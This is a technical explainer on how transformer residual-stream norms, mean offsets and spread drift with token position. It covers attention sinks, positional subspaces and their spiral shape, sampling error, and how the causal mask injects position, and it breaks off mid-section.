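# Drift of residual-stream norms and mean offsets with token position in transformers

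## What is measured along a sequence

Positional drift in a transformer is the change in the model's internal vectors with a token's position in the sequence, beyond what the text itself would explain. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, turn each token (a word or word fragment) of the input into a long vector of numbers and revise that vector many times before predicting what comes next. The average vector at the tenth token usually differs from the average at the thousandth, and the spread around the average and the typical length of the vectors can differ too. This matters in practice to researchers who read concepts off these vectors, because they often fit their methods on short texts and apply them to long ones.

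### The residual stream and attention

The word fragments are tokens, and their positions count from 0. Each position has one running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position in a form equivalent to

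h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ),

where ℓ counts the layers, a(ℓ) is the output of attention and f(ℓ) is the output of a small feed-forward network. Attention carries information between positions, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately. The value of the stream at one layer is an activation, or hidden state.

In the common "pre-layernorm" design, attention and the feed-forward network each receive a copy of the stream that layer normalization has rescaled to a standard size. Each then adds its output to the original, unscaled stream, so nothing in the design keeps the stream's norm constant. The design also makes a layer's contribution easy to isolate, since it is the stream after the layer minus the stream before it (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025).

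For the token at position i, an attention head averages one "value" vector from each position it can attend to, using positive weights that sum to 1. The weights are larger where the token's "query" vector matches a position's "key" vector. A causal mask limits the average to position i and the positions before it, so it covers i + 1 values, from one at position 0 to a thousand at position 999.

Position 0 is a special case because the token there can attend only to itself. Many models place a fixed beginning-of-sequence token at this position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) note in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that Llama-3.2-1B adds one automatically and Qwen-2.5-3B does not. When a model adds this token, the activation at position 0 in any given layer is the same for every prompt. In Qwen-2.5-3B, it depends on the first token of the text.

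The first token also tends to become an attention sink, an early token that receives a large share of the attention from later ones. The term goes back to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55% of a GPT-2 model's heads. Yet the tokens that serve as sinks are usually uninformative, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

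Models differ in how they get information about token order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), now the usual choice in open models, rotates the queries and keys rather than adding anything to the stream, so the attention score between positions m and n depends on position only through n − m. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Models with no explicit position encoding, called NoPE models, have to infer order from the causal mask.

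The trained window is the longest sequence length used in training. Developers can lengthen it by training the model further on longer sequences. The model in *Short Data, Long Context* (2026), for example, was first trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and then on sequences of 128,000.

### Mean, spread and length

Fix one layer, run many texts through the model, and write h_t for the activation at position t. The per-position mean is the average over texts,

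p_t = E[h_t].

Let μ be the average of p_t over all positions under study. The mean offset is p_t − μ. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, call the set of these offsets the positional basis. They split each activation into the global mean μ, an offset for the position, an offset for the text as a whole, and a remainder specific to that text at that position. The positional offsets sum to zero, and the size of each depends on which positions are included in μ, but the difference between two positions, p_t − p_s, does not depend on μ.

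A per-position mean isolates the effect of position only if the texts have comparable content from one position to the next. If every text in the sample opens with a headline, the means at the first few positions will reflect headlines as well as position. *Short Data, Long Context* avoids this problem by comparing hidden states on inputs of repeated tokens, where the content is the same at every position.

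Spread needs a second quantity. The covariance matrix at position t is

S_t = E[(h_t − p_t)(h_t − p_t)ᵀ],

and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance over all coordinates. The activation norm ‖h_t‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the vector. An identity ties the three together. Write h_t = p_t + d_t, where d_t is the deviation of one text from the mean. Then

‖h_t‖² = ‖p_t‖² + 2 p_t·d_t + ‖d_t‖².

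Deviations average to zero, so the middle term vanishes in expectation. The average of ‖d_t‖² is the sum of the coordinates' variances. Hence

E‖h_t‖² = ‖p_t‖² + trace(S_t).

This follows from algebra, so it holds for any model, layer and sample of texts. At position 0 of a model with a fixed opening token, the activation is the same for every text, so S_0 is zero and the whole length comes from the mean.

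The identity also shows that the mean and variance can both change while the norm stays the same, so a norm curve reveals little by itself. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and at early positions half the texts give (6, 8) and the other half (6, −8). Every vector has length 10. The mean is (6, 0), with squared length 36, and the total variance is 64. Now suppose that at late positions the two halves give (8, 6) and (8, −6). Every vector still has length 10, but the mean has moved to (8, 0), with squared length 64, and the total variance has dropped to 36.

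The identity concerns the average squared norm, whereas papers mostly plot the average norm. The square root of the average squared norm (the RMS norm) exceeds the average norm by an amount that depends on how much the norm varies from text to text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured that variation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. The standard deviation of the norm was 8% of its mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. The RMS norm therefore exceeds the average norm by only 0.3% in the Llama model but by about 13% in the Gemma model, which is enough to distort a comparison between curves that use different averages.

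### Growth with depth

Norms also change from layer to layer, often by far more than between ordinary positions. Heimersheim and Turner observed in 2023 that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over the layers of several language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the weight matrices that write into the stream grow at a similar rate. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Heimersheim and Turner guess that the norm grows because layers outweigh old information by writing something slightly larger. Each layer receives only a rescaled copy of the stream, so it cannot easily erase the old information by writing its exact negative.

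The shape of the curve varies between studies. Song and Zhong report that the average norm in GPT-2 increases more than a hundredfold from the bottom of the stack to the top. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports that, on sequences of 100 tokens, the norm rises over GPT-2's early layers and then levels off or declines. It grows exponentially only when the feed-forward networks and layer normalization are removed. The results may differ partly because the studies averaged over different tokens, but neither result confirms this.

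The effect of position has to be measured at a fixed layer. At 4.5% growth per layer, the norm of an activation at layer 30 is about 55% larger than at layer 20 for the same position. Anyone who compared a late token at layer 30 with an early token at layer 20 would mistake this growth across layers for drift with position.

The first token often has a much larger norm than the others. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that its norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 and is typically close to ten times that of the other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the first token is abruptly amplified at one layer, after which its direction is almost the same for every input. The excess can be concentrated in very few coordinates. For example, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a single coordinate of magnitude 17,536 at the first token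 of a baseline model. Padding tokens, which are added to bring the texts in a batch to equal length, can also be irregular because they carry no text and may have only themselves to attend to. Studies therefore often exclude these positions. Baroni and colleagues dropped position 0 and all end-of-text tokens when they computed a typical spread for the final layer, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* computes its norms only over non-padding tokens.

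Early sink positions can dominate the measurement if they are included. When Aparin and Gaintseva pool all positions of the prompt, their figure rises from 8% to 140% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7% to 479% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They attribute the increase to the sink positions. This is plausible, because if 99 tokens have norm 1 and a single token has norm 10, the standard deviation is already 82% of the mean. Such a figure reflects the contrast between the first token and the rest, and is not evidence of a gradual drift from position 100 to position 1,000.

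### Readouts

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant,

score(h) = w·h + b.

The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled activations from one layer, and counts the concept as present when the score passes a threshold. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, fits its probes to the stream entering layer 15 of 30-layer models. One probe recovers an item's place in a list of 20, and another recovers which object the prompt assigned to that item. The objects change places between prompts, so the second label carries no information about position.

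A cosine readout uses a concept direction s of length 1 and ignores the length of the activation:

cos(h, s) = (h·s) / ‖h‖.

Aparin and Gaintseva call this the angular concept score. They compute the direction s by subtracting the mean activation of 256 negative examples from that of 256 positive ones and scaling the result to length 1. The activations all come from the last token of the prompt, but the steering methods they compare use the same direction at every generated token.

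Both kinds of readout thus depend on the token positions of the examples used to build them, and those positions are often early. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts, because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results, and found that existing probe designs generalized poorly to long prompts. Their experiments do not isolate position as the cause, because long prompts also differ in content, and a harmful passage may occupy so little of a long prompt that averaging over all tokens dilutes it.

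The two-coordinate example shows how a readout fitted at early positions can fail at late ones. Suppose the concept is present in texts with a positive second coordinate and absent in the others. At early positions the first coordinate is always 6, so the training data don't determine its weight. A probe with weights (k, 1) and constant −6k scores +8 and −8 there for any k. At late positions the same probe scores 2k + 6 and 2k − 6. With k = 0 it still classifies every text correctly, but with k = 4 the scores are 14 and 2, so it classifies the concept as present in every text. The cosine with the second axis shrinks from ±0.8 to ±0.6, so a cutoff of 0.7 that worked at early positions would miss the concept at every late position. Whether drift harms a real readout depends on how far the mean moves along the readout's direction, on how the spread and length change, and on the threshold.

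## The average activation at each position

### Splitting an activation into four parts

For texts of T tokens each, let h(c,t) be the activation of text c at position t in one layer. In symbols, the four-part split by Song and Zhong is

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

The position term pos(t) is the mean offset. The context term ctx(c) is the average activation over all positions of text c, minus μ. It reflects whatever stays the same throughout the text, such as its topic. Subtracting μ and both terms from the activation leaves resid(c,t), which includes the effect of the particular token.

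Suppose one coordinate takes the values 2, 4 and 6 at the three positions of one text, and 6, 8 and 16 at those of another. The global mean is 7. The averages at the three positions are 4, 6 and 11, so the position terms are −3, −1 and 4. The two texts average 4 and 10, so the context terms are −3 and 3. At the last position of the second text, the global mean and the two terms add up to 14, but the actual value is 16, so the remainder is 2.

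The split is a two-way analysis of variance applied to vectors. The position terms sum to zero, as do the context terms, and the remainders sum to zero within each text and at each position. The total squared deviation from μ is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from position, context and the remainder. In the example, these are 52, 54 and 12, for a total of 118, so position accounts for 44% of the variance. Even pure noise would produce nonzero position terms, so their presence alone is not evidence of drift.

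### Size, rank and overlap with content

Song and Zhong applied the split to four pretrained models and a small one they trained on Shakespeare. They used 6,400 samples and sequences of 512 tokens for the pretrained models, and left out the first token. BERT, unlike the others, attends in both directions. The table gives averages over layers.

| Model and position encoding | Texts | Estimated rank | Relative size | Cosine of position and context terms |
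|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, learned vectors | OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, learned vectors | WikiText | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| BERT, learned vectors | OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BERT, learned vectors | WikiText | 12.6 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM, ALiBi | OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| BLOOM, ALiBi | WikiText | 10.0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2, RoPE | OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
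| Llama 2, RoPE | WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, RoPE | GitHub code | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The estimated rank is the number of directions in which the position terms vary by more than noise would explain. It is about 8 to 13 in every case (7.9 for the Shakespeare model), although the residual stream has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2.

The relative size is a ratio of operator norms, not a share of variance. For a set of centred vectors, the operator norm reflects how much they vary along the direction in which they vary most. Song and Zhong divide this norm for the position terms by the same norm for the whole activations with μ subtracted, and the direction of greatest variation may differ between the two. In the one-coordinate example there is only one direction, so the ratio is the square root of the share of variance, √0.44, or 0.66.

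With more coordinates, the two measures can differ widely. If position contributes a variance of 100 along one direction, and content contributes a variance of 1 along each of 1,000 other directions, the ratio is 1, but position accounts for only 9% of the variance. Adding another content direction with variance 10,000 lowers the ratio to 0.1, although the position terms have not changed.

A ratio near 1 therefore means that the strongest direction of variation in the stream is positional. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, this holds for most of the stack, and the ratio averages 0.84 across layers. It is 1.00 at the input, where the model adds its learned position vectors, and still 0.97 at layer 8, but it falls to 0.075 at the last layer.

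The low ratios for Llama 2 are harder to interpret. Song and Zhong compute a "stable rank", which is the total squared size of the position terms divided by the part along their strongest direction. On OpenWebText it is between 1.00 and 1.05 from layer 1 to layer 11, so almost all of the variation lies along a single direction. The estimated rank is 9 because it also counts much weaker directions that stand out from noise. One possible reason for the single dominant direction is outliers at early positions. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) discards the first 30 tokens of every sequence because activation values there are often hundreds of times larger than normal, while Song and Zhong discard only the first token. If a few such values remained, the Llama 2 figures reflect them more than any gradual drift, but neither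 study tests this.

The last column shows how closely the position terms align in direction with the content terms. Song and Zhong describe this number in one place as an average over pairs of vectors and in another as the maximum over all pairs. They put the value for random vectors at about 0.1. GPT-2 and BERT are below that, and Llama 2 is at two to three times the random value, with large differences between layers. Song and Zhong describe all the models as "nearly orthogonal", which fits GPT-2 much better than Llama 2. The difference matters for readouts because an offset of length 10 with a cosine of 0.32 to a content direction shifts the score along that direction by 3.2.

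### Sampling error

Every per-position mean is an estimate from a finite number of texts. With N independent texts, the estimate p̂_t differs from the true mean p_t by the average of N deviations d_t. The squared length of that average contains N squares and many cross products. The cross products are zero in expectation because the texts are independent, which leaves

E‖p̂_t − p_t‖² = trace(S_t) / N.

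If the spread, the square root of trace(S_t), is 100, an average over 100 texts has a typical error of length 10, and an average over 6,400 texts has an error of 1.25. A researcher with 100 texts would therefore find an offset of length about 10 at every position even in a model with no drift.

Noise also inflates the estimated length of real offsets. If the true offset has length 5, the estimate from 100 texts has an expected squared length of about 25 + 100, or a length of about 11. A simple remedy is to split the texts in half, estimate the offset from each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the dot product averages to the true squared length of 25, apart from a small contribution from the error in μ.

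The error along any one direction is much smaller. If the total spread is 100 and the variance is equal across 1,000 coordinates, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 3.2, and averaging 100 texts gives its mean to within about 0.3. A sample too small to measure the length of the offset may therefore be large enough to measure how far the mean moves along one probe's weights.

BLOOM adds no position information to the stream at the input, so its position terms there should be only noise if the same kinds of token occur at every position. Their relative size should then be about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125, and Song and Zhong report values of 0.012 and 0.013. By layer 5, the ratio on OpenWebText has risen to 0.34.

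Sampling noise can also look like smooth drift. Passages often stay on one subject for many tokens, so a text's activations at positions 300 and 310 tend to deviate from the true means in similar ways. This makes the errors in the two estimated means similar, so the estimated offsets can vary smoothly with position but follow a different path for another set of texts. Repeating the estimate on a second set tests for this.

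### Why the offsets form a spiral

When neighbouring positions have similar means, the offsets follow a smooth path through activation space. Each coordinate of the path is a smooth curve, and a few slow cosine waves approximate such a curve well:

pos(t) ≈ a₁ cos(πt/T) + a₂ cos(2πt/T) + … + a_k cos(kπt/T).

The a's are fixed vectors with one entry per coordinate of the stream, so the whole path stays close to the space they span, which has at most k dimensions. Principal component analysis recovers such a space from the data. It finds the direction along which the offsets vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The leading directions form the positional subspace.

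The same waves produce the curved plots. If the leading component follows half a cosine wave over the sequence and the next follows a full wave, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, since cos 2x = 2 cos²x − 1. Two waves of equal frequency and amplitude but a quarter cycle apart give a circle, and adding a third component that changes steadily turns the circle into a spiral.

Song and Zhong prove a precise version of the link between smoothness and low rank. They scale every offset to length 1 and collect the cosines between all pairs of positions in a T × T table G. Their theorem compares G with a table G_k built only from the k slowest cosine waves:

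‖G − G_k‖ / T ≤ 6 D_m / (8k)^m.

Here ‖·‖ is the operator norm, and D_m is the largest mth-order difference between neighbouring entries of the table, after mirroring it at its edges and multiplying by powers of T. If the table samples a smooth function, D_m stays bounded as the sequence grows. With m = 2 and k = 5, the bound is 0.004 times D₂, and doubling k divides the bound by four. The theorem concerns only the directions of the offsets, because scaling has removed their lengths. It also assumes smoothness and does not explain why a trained model has smooth offsets.

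The measurements agree with this picture. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies hold 95.4% of the squared size of the table of inner products between offsets, and the ten lowest hold 99.7%. GPT-2's stable rank stays close to 2, the value for a circle traversed at constant speed, through most of the layers. When Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on sequences of random tokens, the spiral remained, with an estimated rank of 10.4 and 95.6% of the squared size in the ten lowest frequencies. Random tokens have the same distribution at every position, so the opening lines of documents and other patterns in prose cannot cause the spiral.

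The average does not always vary smoothly with position, however. Song and Zhong also trained a small transformer on sums written as strings of digits, and its table of averages had visible breaks. The ten lowest frequencies held only about 50% of the table's squared size. A version with RoPE was not smooth either. The plus and equals signs in these sums fall within narrow ranges of positions, so the breaks may come partly from content.

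In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) made similar plots using text from old books. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for the first-generation LLaMA-7B. They scaled the activations to length 1, then averaged them over passages and the middle layers. GPT-2's offsets formed a helix whose pattern was visible in every pair of the top six components. In LLaMA, the early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later positions, and the pattern disappeared in the weaker components.

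Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their plots don't show whether the LLaMA pattern comes from RoPE, from attention averages that converge as more tokens precede a position, or from both. With 64 passages, the sampling error in each mean is an eighth of the spread across passages, and averaging over layers removes little of it because every layer processes the same passages. The cloud could therefore contain a slow drift too small to see.

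A spiral is also only weak evidence that the model uses position, because a random walk in a space of many dimensions produces the same smooth curves. If a vector takes an independent random step at each position, its principal components are also cosine waves, of half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. The first three hold about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The walk produces these curves even though nothing in it keeps track of position for later use. A spiral therefore shows only that nearby positions are more alike than distant ones.

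A visible spiral in the average activations does not necessarily have a large effect on a model's output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots average activations in Gemma 3 4B, a model from 2025, by the number of characters since the last line break, rather than by token position as in the other studies. The model can use this count to predict the next line break. The averages form a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22 and are hardly distinct in early layers, yet interventions on the subspace have a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5. At layers 18 to 26, switching off the neurons that respond to particular counts reduces the accuracy of line-break prediction only slightly.

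Song and Zhong examine more directly whether GPT-2 uses the position part of its activations by splitting its attention scores. Each score depends on a pair of activations, so splitting each activation into position and content also divides the score into a part from position alone, a part from content alone and two mixed parts. In more than 43% of the heads, the part from position alone is largest at the current token for over 80% of positions. These heads would favour nearby tokens even if all the content were the same. This shows that position contributes to attention scores, but it does not measure how much that contribution affects GPT-2's predictions.

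### Single coordinates that change steadily with position

Yu and colleagues looked for information about token position in individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call channels. They wanted to reduce the "lost in the middle" problem, in which a long-context model often fails to use a fact in the middle of a long prompt that it would use if the fact were at the beginning or end.

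They averaged the activations over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000, dropped the first 30 positions, and smoothed each coordinate with a moving average over 100 positions. They counted a coordinate as positional if its smoothed curve only rose or only fell. They found such coordinates in most layers of every model of this kind that they tested. Examples are coordinate 213 in Mistral-7B and coordinate 2,393 in Llama-2-7B, which both use RoPE. MPT-30B, which uses ALiBi, and TinyLlama-NoPE-1.1B, which has no position encoding, also have such coordinates. The trend may already be visible after the first attention layer.

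With 2,000 strings, the error in the mean of one coordinate is about 2% of its standard deviation, and smoothing reduces it further. Using random strings also rules out differences in content between early and late positions as the cause. The result is therefore good evidence that the mean shifts along at least some coordinates. However, principal component analysis does not favor the coordinate axes, and a steady rise in one coordinate may be a small part of a larger movement.

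To find out where the trend comes from, Yu and colleagues changed how Mistral-7B processes tokens 400 to 600. Subtracting 200 from the position numbers that RoPE uses had little effect on coordinate 213. Preventing these tokens from attending to the first 400 tokens made its value drop sharply. This suggests that the causal mask is the main source of the trend.

Yu and colleagues next tested the effect on retrieval. They gave Mistral-7B 50 pairs of random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. In the early layers only (2 to 8 in their main account, 1 to 8 in the appendix), they stopped the tokens of the target pair from attending to any earlier token except the first. They then measured attention to the target pair in layers 15 to 20. They had not changed the mask or the position encoding in those layers, so the intervention could affect them only through the residual stream.

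Attention to the target and the accuracy of the answers both increased wherever the target stood in the list. In the middle, attention rose almost to its level at the beginning. Giving the target the position numbers of the first pair instead made the model worse when the target was near the end, and giving it those of the last pair helped only somewhat. Yu and colleagues conclude that position information in the stream contributes to the weakness in the middle. However, the altered mask also keeps the content of earlier pairs out of the target's activations, and this alone might make the target easier to find.

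Yu and colleagues avoided that problem with a narrower experiment, in which they subtracted 0.3 from coordinate 213 at the tokens of one pair, in layers 15 to 20. Attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair in the list, both when they changed the target pair and when they changed another pair ten places after it. The coordinate thus affects where the model attends, whether or not the pair is relevant to the question. A natural control would be to subtract the same amount from a coordinate that does not vary with position.

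The correction multiplies one coordinate by a factor below 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. It applies only in the middle layers and only to the attention of the last token in the prompt, because broader changes made the models unstable. The search for the coordinate starts with those that have a roughly steady trend in more than a quarter of the layers, keeps the ten smoothest, and tests each on 100 retrieval problems. The table shows the accuracy on prompts with 140 pairs and about 10,000 tokens, averaged over five positions for the target.

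| Model | Factor | Unmodified (%) | One coordinate scaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −1 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | −1 | 71.0 | 53.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0 | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0 | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0 | 82.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.2 | 79.6 | 92.5 |
| MPT-30B | 0 | 50.7 | 65.9 |

Six of the eight models improved, by 8 to 15 percentage points. Mistral-7B did not change, and Llama-2-13B lost 17 points. Some models also did worse when the target came first, with Llama-2-7B falling from 77.6% to 63.6%. This fits the idea that the coordinate draws attention towards the start of the prompt. In Vicuna-7B, factors above 1 moved attention further towards the beginning, and negative factors moved it towards the end.

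The gains on other tasks were smaller. On questions about 20 documents, the best average improvement was 9.3 points. The average score on LongBench, a collection of 16 long-context tasks, barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed about the same for the three models Yu and colleagues checked.

A steady trend is not enough to identify a coordinate worth scaling. When Yu and colleagues chose coordinates by trend and smoothness alone, without the trial on retrieval problems, two of five models scored slightly lower on the document questions than they had unmodified. Llama-2-7B fell from 31.3% to 30.1%, and Gemma from 28.0% to 26.5%. Some coordinates that follow position evidently have little to do with the retrieval problem. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and Yu and colleagues note that newer ones such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect on traditional retrieval tests,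 which leaves little to correct there.

### List order in newer designs

Many recent models no longer use the same position encoding in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* tests how this affects position information in the residual stream by comparing three 665-million-parameter designs trained with the same settings. The first uses RoPE in every layer. The second also uses RoPE in every layer, but alternates between full attention and a sliding window of 128 tokens. The third alternates in the same way but has no position encoding in the full-attention layers.

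One probe predicts an item's place in a list of 20, and the other predicts the object assigned to that item. Both use the activation at the label of the item's box. Chance accuracy is 5% for the place and about 1.2% for the object. Each probe was trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on 1,000 others, and the accuracies below are averages over eight repetitions.

| Design | Place, 16K model (%) | Place, 32K model (%) | Object, 16K model (%) | Object, 32K model (%) |
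|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 94.8 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Sliding window, RoPE in every layer | 91.6 | 92.7 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Sliding window, NoPE in full-attention layers | 82.7 | 83.9 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

The position probe scores about nine points lower with RoPE removed from the full-attention layers than in the other sliding-window design, while the object probe is not affected. This suggests that position information becomes harder to read linearly without a general loss of information. The standard deviation over repetitions is at most 0.3 points, so the random choice of prompts does not explain the difference. However, each design was trained only once, so some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

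The column labels 16K and 32K refer to the length of the training sequences. The lists are short, so the probes do not test late positions. They also cannot separate an item's place in the list from its token position, because the two increase together when every item has similar wording.

A further experiment in *Shifting Mechanisms* links the probes to how the models retrieve items. It copies activations from one prompt into another, so that the answer depends on whether the model retrieves by place or by content. Among the 16K models, retrieval by place accounts for 17.6% of the answers with RoPE in every layer and 10.0% in the design with NoPE layers. Across 22 open models, the ratio of retrieval by place to retrieval by content is at least 0.59 in every model with uniform RoPE, and at most 0.53 in every model that varies the encoding between layers, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The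 offsets of GPT-2 or Llama 2 may therefore not carry over to these newer designs.

Most of the published curves also stop at short lengths. Song and Zhong's curves end at 512 tokens, Yu and colleagues' at 1,000, and Ning and colleagues' at 1,024 for GPT-2 and 2,048 for LLaMA. Ruscio and colleagues, who study attention patterns in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, use 256 tokens in most tests and at most 768. None of these studies plots the mean offset against token position for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The longest of these curves, at 2,048 tokens, would cover 1.6% of a 128,000-token window.

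## How position enters the residual stream

With RoPE, position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, but the average activation in RoPE models also changes along the sequence. The main reason is the causal mask, as Yu and colleagues' experiment on Mistral-7B suggested. The mask gives each token a different number of predecessors, and the token at position 0 has none.

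### Models without position encodings

The first evidence came from models that have a causal mask but no position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without position encodings on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model without an encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The model without an encoding also relied on word order, since shuffling the tokens before a given token raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11.

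A small two-layer network trained on each layer's activations to predict the token's position did no better than chance at the input, but it could recover position within four layers. By the middle of the stack, it was about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors. Its predictions were less precise for tokens later in the sequence.

In the same test, a model that attends in both directions had a perplexity of 147 without a positional encoding, compared with about 4 for versions with one. It did poorly because, in two-way attention without an encoding, reordering the other tokens does not change a token's output, a symmetry that *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) describes. The causal mask breaks this symmetry, and Haviv and colleagues conjecture that it lets the model estimate how many tokens come before the current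 one.

Even an untrained transformer without a positional encoding can carry information about position. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, froze a randomly initialized model of this kind and gave it random vectors instead of text. A classifier could still estimate position from the activations because attention outputs vary less at later positions. It did better when the model had more layers.

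The mean output of the first attention layer in this untrained model contains no information about position. Reversing the sign of every input leaves the products of queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same and the output changes sign. The random inputs are as likely as their negatives, so the average output is zero at every position. Recovering position with a probe therefore does not prove that there is a mean offset. After the model was trained on web text, the lowest layer still showed the same decline in variance, but higher layers deviated from this pattern.

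### When the average output depends on position

If an attention head attends uniformly, the token at position i gives weight 1/(i + 1) to the value vector at each position from 0 to i. If the value vectors also have the same mean v̄ at every position, the head's mean output is v̄ at every position. Averaging 1,000 such vectors instead of ten makes the output less variable but does not change its mean.

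For attention in general, let v̄_j be the mean value at position j and v̄ the mean at an ordinary position. Because the weights sum to 1,

E[output at i] = v̄ + Σ_j E[a_ij](v̄_j − v̄) + Σ_j Cov(a_ij, v_j).

This identity is exact, so the mean output can depend on position only if some positions have unusual mean values or if the head gives more weight to certain values than to others.

Preferential weighting alone can create an offset. Suppose each token has a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a head gives the +1 tokens three times the weight of the −1 tokens. At position 0, the head can attend to only one token, so its mean output is 0. At position 1, both values are +1 a quarter of the time and both are −1 a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the output is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the mean is 0.25. The mean rises to 0.34 at position 2 and 0.46 at position 9, and then approaches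 0.5, because the head applies the same weighting to more tokens at later positions.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, constructed heads of this kind with and without RoPE and simulated 10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The mean output rose steeply over the first positions and then levelled off. This shows that a transformer can produce such an offset, although a trained model need not use these particular weights.

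An unusual value at position 0 has a similar effect. If its mean is u and attention is uniform, the mean output is

v̄ + (u − v̄)/(i + 1).

Under uniform attention, the first token's share of the weight is 50% at position 1, but only 1% at position 99 and 0.1% at position 999. An attention sink on the first token slows this decline. If the first token gets K times the weight of any other token, its share at position i is K/(K + i). With K = 1,000, the share is 91% at position 100 and 50% at position 1,000, so the mean keeps changing far into the sequence. Real sinks depend on the query, so their weights need not follow this curve.

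The effect persists even if the first token's value is zero. A head that gives the first token a share w_i of its attention at position i then has a mean output of (1 − w_i)v̄, which changes with w_i. If w_i were the same at every later position, the first token would change the global mean without making later positions differ from each other.

### How the first token becomes distinctive

The first token gains its large norm in the early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured a norm of 1.1 at the input and about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20.

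Some models can produce a similar vector without a fixed opening token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed that token from the input of Llama-3.1-8B and traced what happened at position 0. Attention at position 0 passes on a single value instead of a blend, and the feed-forward networks in the first two layers turn this difference into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text. From the third layer on, position 0 received more than 30% of the attention in 95% of the heads, with or without the opening token. They also cite an experiment in which a token in the middle of a sequence became an attention sink when it could not attend to earlier tokens.

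The token's identity matters more in other cases. Peng and colleagues report that removing the opening token in Mistral-7B reduces the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. Ruscio and colleagues suppressed the sink in Llama-3.2-1B by putting an uncommon token at position 0, but Peng and colleagues found that the sink persisted in the same model when ordinary text came first. The choice of token may explain the disagreement, but neither study tests this.

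### Two sources of position in attention

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the absolute position information in RoPE models to two sources. One is the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At position i, this sum has i + 1 terms. Suppose the exponential is 1 for the token itself and halves with each step back in the text. The sums at successive positions are then 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A token's weight on itself therefore falls from 100% at the first position to 67%, 57% and eventually 50%, even though the scores depend only on distance. Most of this change occurs within the first few tokens.

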